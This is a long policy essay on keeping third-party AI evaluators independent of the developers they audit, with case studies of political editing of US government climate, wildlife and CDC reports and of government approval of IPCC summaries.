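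Payment should never depend on the result. The authors think this rule is insufficient, because an auditor may still believe it will lose the next contract if its report is harsh. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards payment methods that don't make auditors financially dependent on the companies they audit. For example, insurers could pay, or the money could come from a fund run by a regulator, but the authors didn't choose between these options.

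They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of listed US companies since the Enron scandal. The new body could have a second team repeat an audit with the same access, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They suggest that several governments appoint and remove its board members, to stop any one government from capturing it. Private auditors would do most of the work, partly so that no single institution had too much power over AI oversight.

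Evaluators have started to write common standards. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organizations, formed in December 2025. Its founding members included METR, RAND and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. In *AI Evaluator Forum*, its notice for the launch event, Transluce promised a new standard for independent evaluations. According to its full title, that standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations.

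According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. It also covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, and limits on access and publication. They cite AEF-1 to support two further rules, that payment must not depend on results and that evaluators must be free to choose their methods and decide what counts as success or failure. The two documents share several authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation that the rules are right.

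If evaluators disclose that the sponsor could have blocked their report, readers can discount it, but they won't know by how much because they still don't know whether the sponsor used its power.

### Testing without permission

If a researcher never signs an agreement with the developer, the company has no contractual right to review the findings, but its terms of service can still block the research. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues wrote for the Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others often prohibited the research needed to find flaws in their models. A company could suspend a researcher's account or sue, often with no formal route of appeal.

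Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection for outside research. For example, their policies didn't allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to look for threats to US national security. These terms change, and OpenAI had already widened its protections to cover some academic safety research after seeing a draft of Longpre and colleagues' proposal. But OpenAI's permission to publish tests of released models doesn't help much if researchers lose their accounts for running those tests.

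Longpre and colleagues want companies to make two promises. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company wouldn't sue over good-faith research. In the United States, this would mainly limit its use of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (an anti-hacking law) and the section of copyright law that forbids bypassing digital locks. The risk of a lawsuit is real. They report that when OpenAI sought to dismiss a case brought by the New York Times, it alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. A *technical safe harbour* would protect researchers from account suspensions and similar penalties.

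In return, researchers would have to obey the law, protect users' privacy, avoid disrupting the service and report flaws responsibly. If a company disputed a researcher's conduct, the researcher would have to justify it afterwards, in court if necessary. Existing protections for security research were weaker because Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who had acted in good faith, so they could still punish researchers for unwelcome findings.

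The technical promise is harder to keep, because a safety researcher and a criminal may send a model the same requests. Longpre and colleagues accept that someone may have to review exemptions in advance, and suggest involving independent third parties. Their independence is important, because if the company did the reviewing, researchers would again need its permission.

A later paper by 34 authors proposes making safe harbours compulsory. According to Nadine Farid Johnson, the Knight Institute's policy director, it also calls for a central system for reporting flaws. Many researchers report nothing, or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several.

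Brundage and colleagues also support safe harbours for invited auditors. An auditor might fear a lawsuit if an honest report lowered a company's share price, and small evaluators could rationally turn down the riskiest systems, which most need outside scrutiny. Companies could put these protections into their contracts without waiting for a law.

A safe harbour stops a company from punishing researchers for testing its product, but doesn't require the company to give them anything. Researchers who work without permission fully control their conclusions, but they usually see only the finished product.

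### Where supporters disagree

Supporters of the evaluator's last word disagree about which of the sponsor's powers does the most harm.

Charnock and colleagues propose protecting findings through the contract between the evaluator and the developer. Evaluators working inside a company would keep editorial control and publish detailed reports at least once a quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not remove a finding because it was unfavourable, and the evaluator would tell readers when a redaction affected the conclusions. If the developer refused a request for information, it would have to give the evaluator its reasons. Companies could adopt this approach immediately because it needs no new law or institution, but nothing would oblige them to keep these terms in the next contract.

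Kalkar and colleagues are warier of evaluators who work inside companies on terms the companies set. They fear that this arrangement will become normal and that evaluation will serve developers more than the public, so they want separate funding and outside bodies that decide who qualifies as an evaluator. Some of this is under way. A California law passed in September 2026 lets a state agency designate independent verification organizations, though no developer has to use one. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require large developers to be assessed every six months by organizations licensed through the Commerce Department. Licensing would reduce companies' control over evaluators but give the government some control over them, because an evaluator that needs a licence has a reason not to anger whoever grants it.

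Several proposals aim to make evaluators less dependent on any single funder. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the first money. No evaluator would then depend on a single developer, but the developers' own industry body would have helped to set up the fund. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, a forum post, proposes nonprofit auditors that take money from companies, governments and donors. No funder would be indispensable, and no company would have a seat on an auditor's board. Auditors would also commit in advance to publishing their results when the model launched, which would make it harder to delay or suppress bad results.

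Separate funding alone would not be enough. METR takes no fee from developers, but it still felt pressure to stay on good terms with them because it depends on them for access, which a common fund can't provide.

Advocates of safe harbours avoid the problem by removing the need for permission, but the evidence they get is shallower. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* treats independence more broadly, as depending on who controls the computers, money and model access. It judges independence by whether evaluators can publish, replicate and continue their work. Kenya got access through a joint test of AI agents, and the public record doesn't show how long that access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it. The paper recommends written terms that run for several years. An evaluator whose access is secure for three years has much less to fear from publishing an unwelcome finding in the first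 year.

A contract is the quickest way to protect the text of a report. But the pressure on METR came from its need for future access, so guaranteeing that access by law or a long-term agreement would probably do more for its independence than changing who pays.

### Errors and hazards

The main proposals for giving evaluators the last word all keep some checks on them. The most serious objection to the idea is that an evaluator whom nobody can overrule might publish a false alarm that ruins a product, or a detail that helps someone build a weapon. That objection would be decisive if the proposals removed every check.

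Advocates answer the worry about errors by pointing to the safeguards already described: the company gets a chance to correct the draft, its objections go on record, and an oversight body can have the audit repeated. They can also point out that a company can publicly contest a false alarm, while few people ever learn of a secret edit.

Developers have less reason to point out an evaluator's errors when those errors flatter the company, such as a missed dangerous capability, and outsiders usually can't repeat the test. A sponsor's veto wouldn't solve this problem, because the sponsor would have no wish to block a favourable report. A second auditor with the same access is a better check, but a more expensive one.

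Advocates accept the redaction of hazardous information. Brundage and colleagues note that even the questions and answer keys for a biosecurity test may be too dangerous to publish. Researchers who work without permission are harder to restrain. One who irresponsibly published a dangerous method would lose the safe harbour's protection, but by then anyone could have copied it. Longpre and colleagues reply that terms of service deter honest researchers more than malicious ones, who can look for the same flaws without telling anyone. That is a good reason to permit the research, but not to publish all its findings immediately, and their proposal requires responsible disclosure.

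Someone must still decide what is too dangerous or too secret to publish. Charnock and colleagues give the developer a narrow right to redact and let the evaluator flag the important gaps. Brundage and colleagues would send disputes over redaction to arbitration or, once one exists, a standards body. Flagging is faster and cheaper, but a developer that abuses its right to redact can still hide the evidence for an unwelcome conclusion. A neutral arbitrator could restore that evidence, provided they could see the disputed passage and rule before the model's launch.

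## What political editing did to US agency science reports

The argument for giving evaluators the last word depends on the assumption that people with the power to change a finding will sometimes misuse that power. Outsiders can rarely check whether this has happened, but in a few disputes over US government science, investigators obtained drafts, emails or testimony and could compare what the scientists wrote with what officials wanted to publish.

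### The White House and the climate reports

In 2001 Philip Cooney became chief of staff of the White House Council on Environmental Quality, which helps devise and promote the president's environmental policies. He had spent more than 15 years at the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, where he led the climate team. He was a lawyer with no scientific training, as Revkin (2005) reported in *Bush Aide Softened Greenhouse Gas Links to Global Warming*.

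Cooney reviewed reports from the Climate Change Science Program, which coordinated research across 13 federal agencies. These reports included its annual report to Congress, *Our Changing Planet*, and a ten-year strategic plan for climate research, published in July 2003. Rick Piltz, a senior associate in the program's office, described the process at a House hearing, *Allegations of Political Interference with the Work of Government Climate Change Scientists* (2007). He compiled the annual report from contributions by about 90 scientists and program managers. After agency experts had checked and approved the draft, it went to the White House, where Cooney marked it up.

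| Report | Draft | After White House editing |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic plan | Warming "will also affect Arctic land areas" | Warming "may also affect Arctic land areas" |
| Strategic plan | Models "have demonstrated" that recent changes "are consistent with" a significant human contribution | Models "have indicated" that the changes "are likely consistent with" one |
| Strategic plan | Abrupt changes with "potentially severe impacts" | "potentially significant (positive or negative) impacts" |
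| *Our Changing Planet* | Observations "indicate that the Earth is undergoing" rapid change | They "point to the conclusion that the Earth may be undergoing" it |
| *Our Changing Planet* | Tracing ecological changes to climate is "difficult" | It is "extremely difficult" |

The pattern of the changes showed that they were political, because nearly all of them shifted the reports in the same direction, though a cautious scientist might have made any one of them. James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, testified that the edits "consistently are always of one nature, and that is to raise doubt", according to the House committee's summary, *Committee Examines Political Interference with Climate Science* (2007).

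The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform counted the edits to the strategic plan in *Political Interference with Climate Change Science Under the Bush Administration* (2007). Over four rounds, Cooney and his colleague Bryan Hannegan made at least 181 edits that exaggerated or emphasized scientific uncertainty, and at least 113 more that played down the human role in warming. Dozens of each kind remained in the published plan, but the committee gave no exact figure. In November 2002 the program's director, James Mahoney, and his colleague Richard Moss told Cooney that they had accepted about 80 per cent of his office's roughly 110 revisions to *Our Changing Planet*.

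Some edits removed whole subjects. Cooney crossed out a paragraph on shrinking glaciers and snowpack and wrote that it was "straying from research strategy into speculative findings/musings". His office also removed nine references to the National Assessment, a major 2000 study of how climate change could affect the United States. Cooney testified that he thought a legal settlement barred any mention of it. But a White House science official had told him in March 2003 that the plaintiffs had withdrawn the lawsuit without any agreement.

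Piltz resigned in protest in March 2005. The Government Accountability Project, a nonprofit that gives whistleblowers legal help, represented him and passed the marked-up drafts to the New York Times, which published the story on June 8. Cooney resigned two days later, and within days the Times reported that ExxonMobil had hired him, according to the Government Accountability Project's *Bush Administration Censor Resigns, Moves to ExxonMobil*.

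His departure did not end the editing. In July 2006 Thomas Karl, director of the National Climatic Data Center, was due to testify to Congress that human influences "dominated" modern climate change. The White House council changed the word to "affected". The White House budget office deleted his statement that humans were very likely responsible for many of the observed changes, and asked whether this was his personal opinion or the administration's position. Karl's agency successfully resisted some other edits.

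### The climate section that disappeared

In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was preparing the *Report on the Environment*, its first national overview of the environment. The draft quoted the National Academy of Sciences, the country's leading scientific body: "Greenhouse gases are accumulating in the atmosphere as a result of human activities". Cooney replaced this sentence with one acknowledging only that some activities emit gases that "may affect" the balance of radiation, "thereby potentially affecting climate". He also added a reference to a paper by the astronomers Willie Soon and Sallie Baliunas that disputed that the twentieth century had been unusually warm. The American Petroleum Institute had partly funded the paper.

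"These changes must be made," Cooney wrote on the cover sheet. A budget official told the EPA that it could make no further changes.

EPA staff gave their administrator, Christine Todd Whitman, three options. She could accept the edits, but the agency would then face "severe criticism" for "poorly representing the science". She could cut the climate section. Or she could refuse the White House's terms and try to negotiate. Staff thought negotiating was the only way to get a credible section, but that it would antagonize the White House and probably fail. Whitman cut the section, and The New York Times reported the deletion that June after obtaining an internal memo.

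James Connaughton, who chaired the White House council, later defended the outcome in *Testimony of James L. Connaughton* (2007). He pointed out that none of the disputed edits reached the published report, which instead referred readers to two longer government documents on climate. But Cooney had also edited those documents, *Our Changing Planet* and the draft strategic plan.

A count of altered sentences would miss this case because the published report had no climate section. Whitman may well have protected the agency's credibility by refusing to publish a misleading text, but readers still did not get the finding. The EPA had already dropped climate from its annual air-quality report, more quietly, after Cooney asked in August 2002 why the report mentioned it at all. The agency prepared talking points in case anyone asked about the omission.

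### The officials' defence

Connaughton told Congress that administrations of both parties routinely circulate reports among agencies for comment, and that lawyers, economists and other non-scientists properly take part. He added that Piltz was not a scientist either. (Hannegan, who made some of the edits, was.)

The committee's Republicans made a more detailed defence in *Preliminary Minority Views on Draft Committee Report* (2007). They wrote that nearly 30 agencies had commented on the strategic plan and that Mahoney, who held a doctorate in meteorology, decided which comments to accept. Mahoney confirmed in 2005 that he had held final authority. He said that, to the best of his knowledge, the council's edits had misstated no specific scientific fact, though some had "challenged the degree of confidence" in scientific statements.

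The paperwork weakens this defence because it shows that edits went through despite objections from Mahoney and Moss. Cooney had inserted the phrase "in the long run" into a sentence about when climate models would provide information on damage to ecosystems. Mahoney and Moss objected that research was already providing this information, but the phrase stayed. They warned that another of his deletions would make the report "less accurate and less balanced", but the paragraph was still removed. Mahoney was also a presidential appointee, so even if he had the authority to refuse an edit, he may not have felt free to use it.

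Officials also argued that they had relied on the National Academy's 2001 report. In one case, White House reviewers wanted the EPA to replace the Academy's judgement that recent changes were "likely mostly" due to human activity, along with its caveat about natural variability, with the Academy's statement that a causal link "cannot be unequivocally established". Connaughton saw this as at most a change of emphasis. Drew Shindell, a NASA climate scientist, called the replacement technically true but misleading. Shindell's view is more convincing, because the Academy's main conclusion was about what was likely, and readers of the new sentence would learn only that the link was not certain.

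Cooney's April 2003 memo to the vice president's office is even less consistent with reliance on the Academy. In it, he acknowledged that the Academy and the UN climate panel both considered the twentieth century the warmest in a thousand years, and he welcomed the Soon and Baliunas paper as a "counterbalance" to them.

The strongest part of the defence is that officials are entitled to word their own policy. When the EPA drafted its refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, a White House reviewer objected to quotations from the Academy on the grounds that "This is not a survey of the science, but a legal argument." A government can reasonably choose which arguments to make in a legal document, though the Supreme Court rejected the EPA's legal argument in April 2007. The strategic plan was partly policy, since it set research priorities, but it also described what scientists knew. The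 *Report on the Environment* was hardly policy at all, because the EPA meant it to describe what the agency did and did not know. Officials who disagreed with the agency's scientists could have published a reply under their own names.

The Republicans were right that the count of 294 edits should be treated with caution. The committee's staff classified the edits, nobody commissioned an independent scientific review of each one, and the committee approved the report on a party-line vote (American Institute of Physics, 2007). The total shows how often the White House made edits in one direction, but some of those edits may have been justified.

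Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who testified at the first hearing, thought both sides were at fault. The Democratic staff's own briefing memo cited three papers to suggest that global warming was making hurricanes more intense, but left out that researchers who worked on each of the three had since joined a statement by about 120 experts that "No consensus has been reached on this issue."

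### Endangered species

Cooney's edits mostly changed how confident a report sounded. Julie MacDonald, a political appointee at the Interior Department, also disputed measurements. She was a deputy assistant secretary with authority over the Fish and Wildlife Service, which decides which species need legal protection and which land is critical to their survival. She was a civil engineer with no training in biology. After an anonymous complaint in 2006 accused her of bullying staff into changing scientific documents, the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, investigated.

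The inspector general reported in March 2007 that MacDonald had repeatedly edited and disputed the biologists' work, and had sent internal documents to outside groups that were challenging the Service's decisions. He found nothing illegal, but concluded that she had broken federal rules on non-public information. Biologists had put the nesting range of the southwestern willow flycatcher, an endangered bird, at 2.1 miles. The Service's director, Dale Hall, told investigators that MacDonald wanted 1.8, so that the range would not extend into an area of California where her husband's family had a ranch.

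MacDonald resigned soon afterwards. The Service re-examined eight decisions and announced in November 2007 that it would revise seven. In December 2008 the inspector general concluded in a second report that her involvement had potentially jeopardized 13 of the 20 decisions examined. In 2010 the Service corrected one decision by expanding the critical habitat of the California red-legged frog from about 450,000 acres to about 1.6 million.

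Other edits made no difference to the outcome. MacDonald had changed an early finding on the white-tailed prairie dog so that the species did not get a full review. The Service eventually did the review and decided in 2010 that the species did not need protection. The interference was still improper, because nobody could have known the answer until the biologists had done the review.

### The disease-control agency's weekly reports

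The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes much of its research in the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*, whose editors had traditionally worked without political approval. In September 2020 Politico reported that political appointees at the CDC's parent department had been demanding to see Covid-19 reports before publication and seeking changes to them. Paul Alexander, an adviser to the department's communications chief, had accused the agency in an August email of trying to hurt President Trump. He wanted changes to reports on children that the CDC had already published, and insisted that the agency publish nothing more until he had read and agreed with it.

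After investigating, a House subcommittee said in December 2020 that appointees had tried to alter or block at least 13 reports. The journal's editor, Charlotte Kent, testified that she had been told to delete Alexander's email and understood that the instruction came from the CDC's director, Robert Redfield. Redfield said he had told staff to ignore Alexander's comments. Kent also said that a report on an outbreak at a Georgia summer camp came out later than planned, after Redfield had testified to Congress. The department replied that Kent had repeatedly denied any political interference in the journal's process.

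The evidence of pressure is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changed the journal's conclusions. Alexander had to ask the editors for changes, whereas the White House could tell the EPA that the agency had no further say over the text. Alexander lost his post within a week of Politico's story. The clearest reversals concerned the CDC's public guidance. In March 2021, an internal review identified three documents not written primarily by CDC staff, and the agency removed or replaced them.

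### How common was it?

Investigators look into cases because someone has complained, so the cases can't show how common interference is. In *Atmosphere of Pressure*, Donaghy, Freeman and colleagues (2007) tried to measure how common it was in climate science. Their report came from the Government Accountability Project and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit that campaigns on science and the environment. In the summer of 2006 the Union posted a questionnaire to 1,630 climate scientists at seven federal agencies and departments, and 279 (17 per cent) returned it. The Union's methodology note, *2006 UCS Survey of Federal Climate Scientists* (2019), gives a response rate of 19 per cent because it also counts 29 replies from an independent research centre that served as a comparison.

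The Union later posted the full results as *UCS Climate Scientist Survey Text and Responses (Federal)* (2019). Of the scientists who answered the question, 43 per cent had experienced edits during review that changed the meaning of findings, or had perceived them in other people's work. This figure, which the Union gave Congress, includes the 15 per cent (41 people) who had experienced such edits personally.

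Fox News' *Bad Research, Worse Reporting on Global Warming* quoted an objection from STATS, a group that checked statistics in the news, that if one scientist in an office of ten suffers interference and tells the other nine, all ten can report it. The 15 per cent figure avoids this problem, but it is probably too high for the whole group because scientists with a grievance had more reason to return the questionnaire. Fear of reprisal could also have kept some victims from replying, though the survey was anonymous. If none of the scientists who did not reply had experienced such an edit, the share would fall to 41 in 1,630, or about 2.5 per cent. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Union says the results are not meant to represent all the scientists it contacted.

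Another widely quoted result, that 150 scientists had experienced at least 435 incidents of political interference in five years, needs even more caution. Respondents ticked a range, such as "1-5" or "More than 20", and 435 is the sum of the lowest number in each range. Seven people who ticked the highest range account for 147 of the total. The total also includes self-censorship, fear of retaliation and burdensome new administrative rules, which were the most common complaint, so it is not a count of altered findings.

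Eighty-eight per cent of the respondents agreed that federal climate research was generally excellent. This fits Piltz's testimony that officials seldom interfered with papers in technical journals but stepped in when the science was about to reach Congress or the public.

### The opposite complaint in 2026

Politicians can also accuse the scientists of bias. In August 2025 the EPA proposed to rescind its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine responded with a fast-tracked review, which concluded in September that the evidence for harm from these gases was "beyond scientific dispute" (Guillén, 2026, *House Republicans target National Academies climate report*).

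In April 2026 three Republican chairmen on the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee questioned whether the review had been independent. They asked how the Academies had chosen its members and who had paid for it, including any private donors. They noted that a law requiring balance and openness on federal advisory committees does not fully apply to the Academies. They also cited a climate chapter that had been retracted from a reference manual for judges amid concerns about undisclosed conflicts of interest.

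These are fair questions, and Democrats had asked much the same ones about the Soon and Baliunas paper. Connaughton replied then that federal agencies had supplied most of that paper's money and that distinguished scientists had written it. In both cases, the source of the money is a reason to examine the work closely but can't show whether it is right. The review's speed also proves little, because the Academies had to finish before the EPA decided. The chairmen did not allege that anyone had altered the reviewers' conclusions, which was the central charge against Cooney.

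The dispute became harsher in July, when the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee rejected the Academies' claims that some records were confidential and set a deadline of July 31. The chairmen wrote that until the committee received everything, the public should "carefully evaluate" the findings in light of the unresolved questions. Disclosure would help readers judge the review. But an open-ended demand for documents can also cast doubt on a finding without identifying an error in it, and it puts pressure on an institution that receives federal money. Guillén reports that the EPA stopped disputing the science in its final rule and relied mainly on legal arguments.

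### How the edits came to light

Most of the documented edits made a finding sound less certain or removed it, and few replaced a true statement with a false one. Readers of the published reports therefore did not expose them. Each case became public because an insider complained or leaked. Piltz resigned, someone leaked the EPA memo, an anonymous complaint started the MacDonald investigation, and Politico obtained the CDC emails. Federal agencies later wrote scientific integrity policies in response to cases like these.

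The insiders needed help from people who could demand documents. The House investigation of the climate edits began in July 2006 with a joint request from the Republican committee chairman, Tom Davis, and the senior Democrat, Henry Waxman. The White House resisted, and by the first hearing, in January 2007, it had handed over only nine non-public documents, which Waxman complained added little. The committee eventually obtained about 27,000 pages and published its report in December 2007, more than four years after the strategic plan came out.

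The drafts survived partly because the editing left a written record. Cooney wrote on paper copies, and Mahoney put his objections in a memo. But officials sometimes tried to leave less of a record. When Cooney told colleagues that the EPA would drop its climate section, he added, "Please do not discuss by e-mail."

The review process that officials cited in their defence also helped preserve the evidence. Cooney estimated that the strategic plan had gone to 17 agencies and five White House offices, so dozens of people could have kept a copy. An AI evaluator's draft may go to only one company, whose staff have signed confidentiality agreements. If a government stops the reports altogether, as the White House did with CAISI's in June 2026, outsiders have no published version to compare with a leaked draft.

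## Whether line-by-line government approval changes a scientific summary

White House officials edited the climate reports of the early 2000s in private, and nearly all their changes leaned in the same direction. Governments also edit the IPCC's climate summaries, but they do it in front of the scientists, rival governments and outside observers. Findings should therefore be more likely to survive editing by interested parties at the IPCC than anywhere else.

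### How the IPCC approves a summary

The IPCC has 195 member countries and does no research of its own. Each assessment takes five to seven years. Three working groups of scientists review the published literature on the physical climate, the effects of climate change, and mitigation (ways to limit emissions). Each group writes an underlying report of more than a thousand pages and a Summary for Policymakers of about thirty. A synthesis report, with its own summary, then combines the three.

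Experts review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and governments review the last. The 2014 mitigation report drew more than 38,000 comments, according to *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), whose Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports on the approval sessions. After the written comments, the scientists revise the summary and take it to a plenary, a meeting open to all member governments.

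Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, describes how the plenary works. The text is shown on a screen. The scientists responsible for that section sit on the podium beside the chair, explain the evidence and answer delegates' questions. The chair presses delegates for specific wording, and the scientists say whether each proposal fits the underlying report. If the argument drags on, the chair sends the objecting governments and the scientists to a smaller meeting, called a contact group or a huddle, to find wording that the plenary can accept.

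The scientists can therefore refuse a sentence that the evidence does not support. They also decide how much confidence to attach to each finding, as the IPCC's chair, Hoesung Lee, reminded delegates in 2023. But approval requires consensus, so they cannot force a true sentence into the summary, and the procedure protects readers from false statements much better than from omissions.

A government that objects alone has limited power, because the IPCC can record a differing view when it fails to reach consensus. In 1995 Saudi Arabia objected to a sentence but withdrew its objection when it faced being the only country named in a footnote.

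According to the IPCC's fact sheet on approval, governments "accept" the underlying report as a comprehensive, objective and balanced account, without discussing it line by line. After that, apart from minor editorial corrections, the authors may change the report only to make it consistent with the approved summary. They must list these changes in writing, and the summary must itself agree with the report's evidence.

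### How eight summaries changed

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared the draft that governments received for written comment with the approved version for all eight summaries from the IPCC's fourth and fifth assessments, completed in 2007 and 2014. Every summary grew, by between 17 and 53 per cent, excluding figures and tables. The average length rose from 5,572 to 7,270 words in the fourth assessment and from 8,309 to 10,518 in the fifth.

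They also divided the number of words deleted from each summary by the number added. For six of the eight, the ratio was 0.17 or lower, so the revisions added far more words than they deleted. The ratio was 0.47 for the 2007 summary on impacts and 0.33 for the 2014 summary on mitigation. Published accounts describe the plenaries for both summaries as unusually tense, and both summaries lost figures.

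Mach and colleagues catalogued all 886 revisions to the 2014 summary on impacts and classified each by its purposes. The scientists made 598 of them before the plenary, mostly to improve clarity, rigour and explanation. The 288 plenary revisions were more often meant to add examples, make the text more relevant to policy, or adjust its emphasis and balance. The category closest to Cooney's edits, changes to how strongly the text qualified a finding, made up about 5 per cent of the purposes before the plenary and 6 per cent during it. Mach and colleagues do not report how many of these changes made a finding sound less certain.

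Three of the four authors had helped edit the IPCC volume they studied most closely, and one of them, Chris Field, had co-chaired the working group that produced it. Katharine Mach, another of the editors, classified the revisions by purpose, and Patrick Freeman, the only author who had not edited the volume, checked her work. Unlike the word counts, this classification depends on judgement. Someone who helped get a text approved may well see a change as a clarification when an outsider would see it as a concession.

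Gabriel Chan, who worked on the 2014 mitigation report, told Inside Climate News in *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* that the study matched his experience but did not examine how well the final summaries represent the full reports. That comparison matters most for detecting distortion, because a summary can grow by half and still lose its most important point.

Mach and colleagues did count words for several subjects that governments had fought over:

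| Subject | Summary | Words in draft | Words in final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rise in temperature | Physical science, 2013 | 132 | 217 |
| The apparent pause in warming | Physical science, 2013 | 54 | 128 |
| Cumulative emissions | Physical science, 2013 | 145 | 275 |
| Global economic impacts | Impacts, 2014 | 113 | 259 |
| Box on the climate treaty's objective | Impacts, 2014 | 445 | 593 |
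| International cooperation | Mitigation, 2014 | 677 | 233 |
| Box on the climate treaty's objective | Synthesis, 2014 | 156 | 0 |

Most disputed passages grew, because delegates asked for more context until they could all accept the text. When they could not agree, the text shrank or disappeared. The box on the treaty's objective had both outcomes in the same year, so the subject alone does not explain the difference. Mach and colleagues think the mood of the session and the skill of the chairs also mattered.

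The passage on cumulative emissions in the 2013 summary shows how scientists can prepare for government objections. It included the idea of a carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that the world can emit before warming passes a given level. According to *Changing climate change*, a study of how the idea spread, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions, which was reportedly the last part of the summary to win approval. The scientists had learned from review comments and rumours that some governments would object, and had written the underlying chapter with those objections in mind. The passage stayed in the summary and nearly doubled in length.

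### The 2014 mitigation summary

The mitigation plenary met in Berlin in April 2014, with 107 governments present. Some of the draft's figures showed emissions from countries grouped by income. At the time, governments were negotiating what became the 2015 Paris Agreement, and one of the hardest questions was which countries would have to cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol had set emission targets only for developed countries. Grouping countries by income drew attention to how fast emissions were growing in countries the protocol had exempted.

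Hughes compared the written comments governments had submitted beforehand. Developed countries generally wanted the summary to emphasize present and future emissions, while developing countries wanted more emphasis on historical ones. Both sides could cite accurate figures. In Berlin, a contact group worked on the groupings over three days but failed to agree. The plenary then removed the figures, the related paragraphs and the references to the matching parts of the underlying report. According to Hughes, governments that opposed the income groups worried that policymakers would use the summary in the treaty negotiations.

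The underlying report kept the income groups. Third World Network reported that Bolivia's delegate rejected any reference to them in the underlying chapters and wanted the objection recorded. According to Third World Resurgence, Saudi Arabia called their use "unacceptable" and argued that the IPCC normally grouped countries by region or by their status under the climate treaty. Governments still accepted the report, because neither objection could remove a chapter. Some of the scientists then published the deleted figures in the journal *Science*, with an account of what had happened.

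The plenary also cut the section on international cooperation by two-thirds. Robert Stavins, the Harvard economist who had led work on the section, complained publicly in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins, 2014) and posted the deleted text on his blog. In a follow-up post, Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, he wrote that governments had objected because the passages conflicted with their positions in the treaty talks, and had not questioned the passages' scientific validity. In the IPCC's *Letter to Prof Stavins* (2014), the working group's three co-chairs replied that his questions were "relevant and important".

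Stavins had approved the shortened text. He told a reporter, in an article carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, that refusing "would have brought down the house of cards", because governments would then have rejected the summary. So a scientist's right to refuse a change can be hard to use late in the week, when one refusal could lead governments to reject the whole document, including the work of hundreds of colleagues.

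In the same article, Field maintained that the approved text was entirely consistent with the science, although some statements had become "like Christmas trees with 57 different qualifying statements". Field and Stavins could both be right, because the criticism of the mitigation summary, as Carbon Brief noted, was about what it left out. Every remaining sentence could be accurate even though the summary had lost most of what the scientists wanted to tell readers about international agreements.

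Many of the delegates were also negotiating the treaty, and Stavins later put some of the blame on this double role. He thought asking them to approve text on the same questions "may just have been an impossible task".

### The March 2023 synthesis

Governments had less new material to argue about in the summary of the sixth assessment's synthesis report, since they had already approved much of its wording in earlier summaries. Approving it still took a week of meetings in Interlaken, Switzerland, which finished 49 hours late. IISD's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) shows outsiders which governments asked for which changes in the plenary.

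Governments' demands sometimes offset each other. India asked to remove a sentence explaining that carbon dioxide levels in 2019 were higher than at any time in at least two million years, arguing that it gave policymakers nothing to act on. About twenty governments objected, and the sentence stayed as it was. In another dispute, India, China, Saudi Arabia and others wanted figures for emissions since 1850, while the United States, Australia and New Zealand stressed the acceleration since 1990. The scientists confirmed that both sets of figures were accurate, and the summary included both, which told readers more than either side's preferred version would have.

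Other compromises were weaker than what they replaced. Denmark, supported by Norway and Germany, wanted a statement that electricity from solar and wind power was "now cheaper than energy from fossil fuels in many regions". Saudi Arabia strongly opposed it. The scientists offered a sentence saying that keeping high-emission systems "may, in some regions and sectors, be more expensive" than switching to low-emission ones, and the plenary approved the paragraph. The replacement is true, but a minister who reads it will not learn that solar and wind power were already cheaper in many places.

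Saudi Arabia also got a qualification added to a headline finding. The draft compared the emissions expected from existing and planned fossil fuel infrastructure with the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C of warming. The final headline specified that these were emissions "without additional abatement", meaning without further measures to capture or reduce them. It also omitted a comparison with the budget for 2°C, although Luxembourg, Germany and China objected to the removal.

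France wanted to add a diagram tracing the chain from emissions to warming, and at least fourteen other countries supported it. Saudi Arabia, India and China opposed it, and India suggested a figure on historical and regional emissions instead. A small group met to discuss it but failed to agree, and the summary was published without France's figure. Jim Skea, a co-chair of the mitigation group, told delegates that many of the scientists were disappointed too.

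Governments other than the fossil fuel producers also protected their interests. Kenya wanted to restore wording on how much the richest individuals contribute to emissions, and the United States objected. Germany and France wanted the summary to describe the risks of removing carbon dioxide from the air. Saudi Arabia's delegate warned that her country would then want similar language about the feasibility of solar and other renewable energy.

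According to IISD, the authors "hold the pen", and governments could not change their findings. The scientists turned down many requests. When Iran wanted to mention natural causes of warming, for example, an author objected that their contribution was minimal. But Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* cites news reports that countries producing fossil fuels and meat had won changes that directly contradicted scientific evidence. IISD's record of the plenary contains several examples of softer wording, which supports the charge that governments diluted the summary. It gives much less support to the charge that they made the summary false. However, it covers only the plenary, and delegates settled much of the wording elsewhere.

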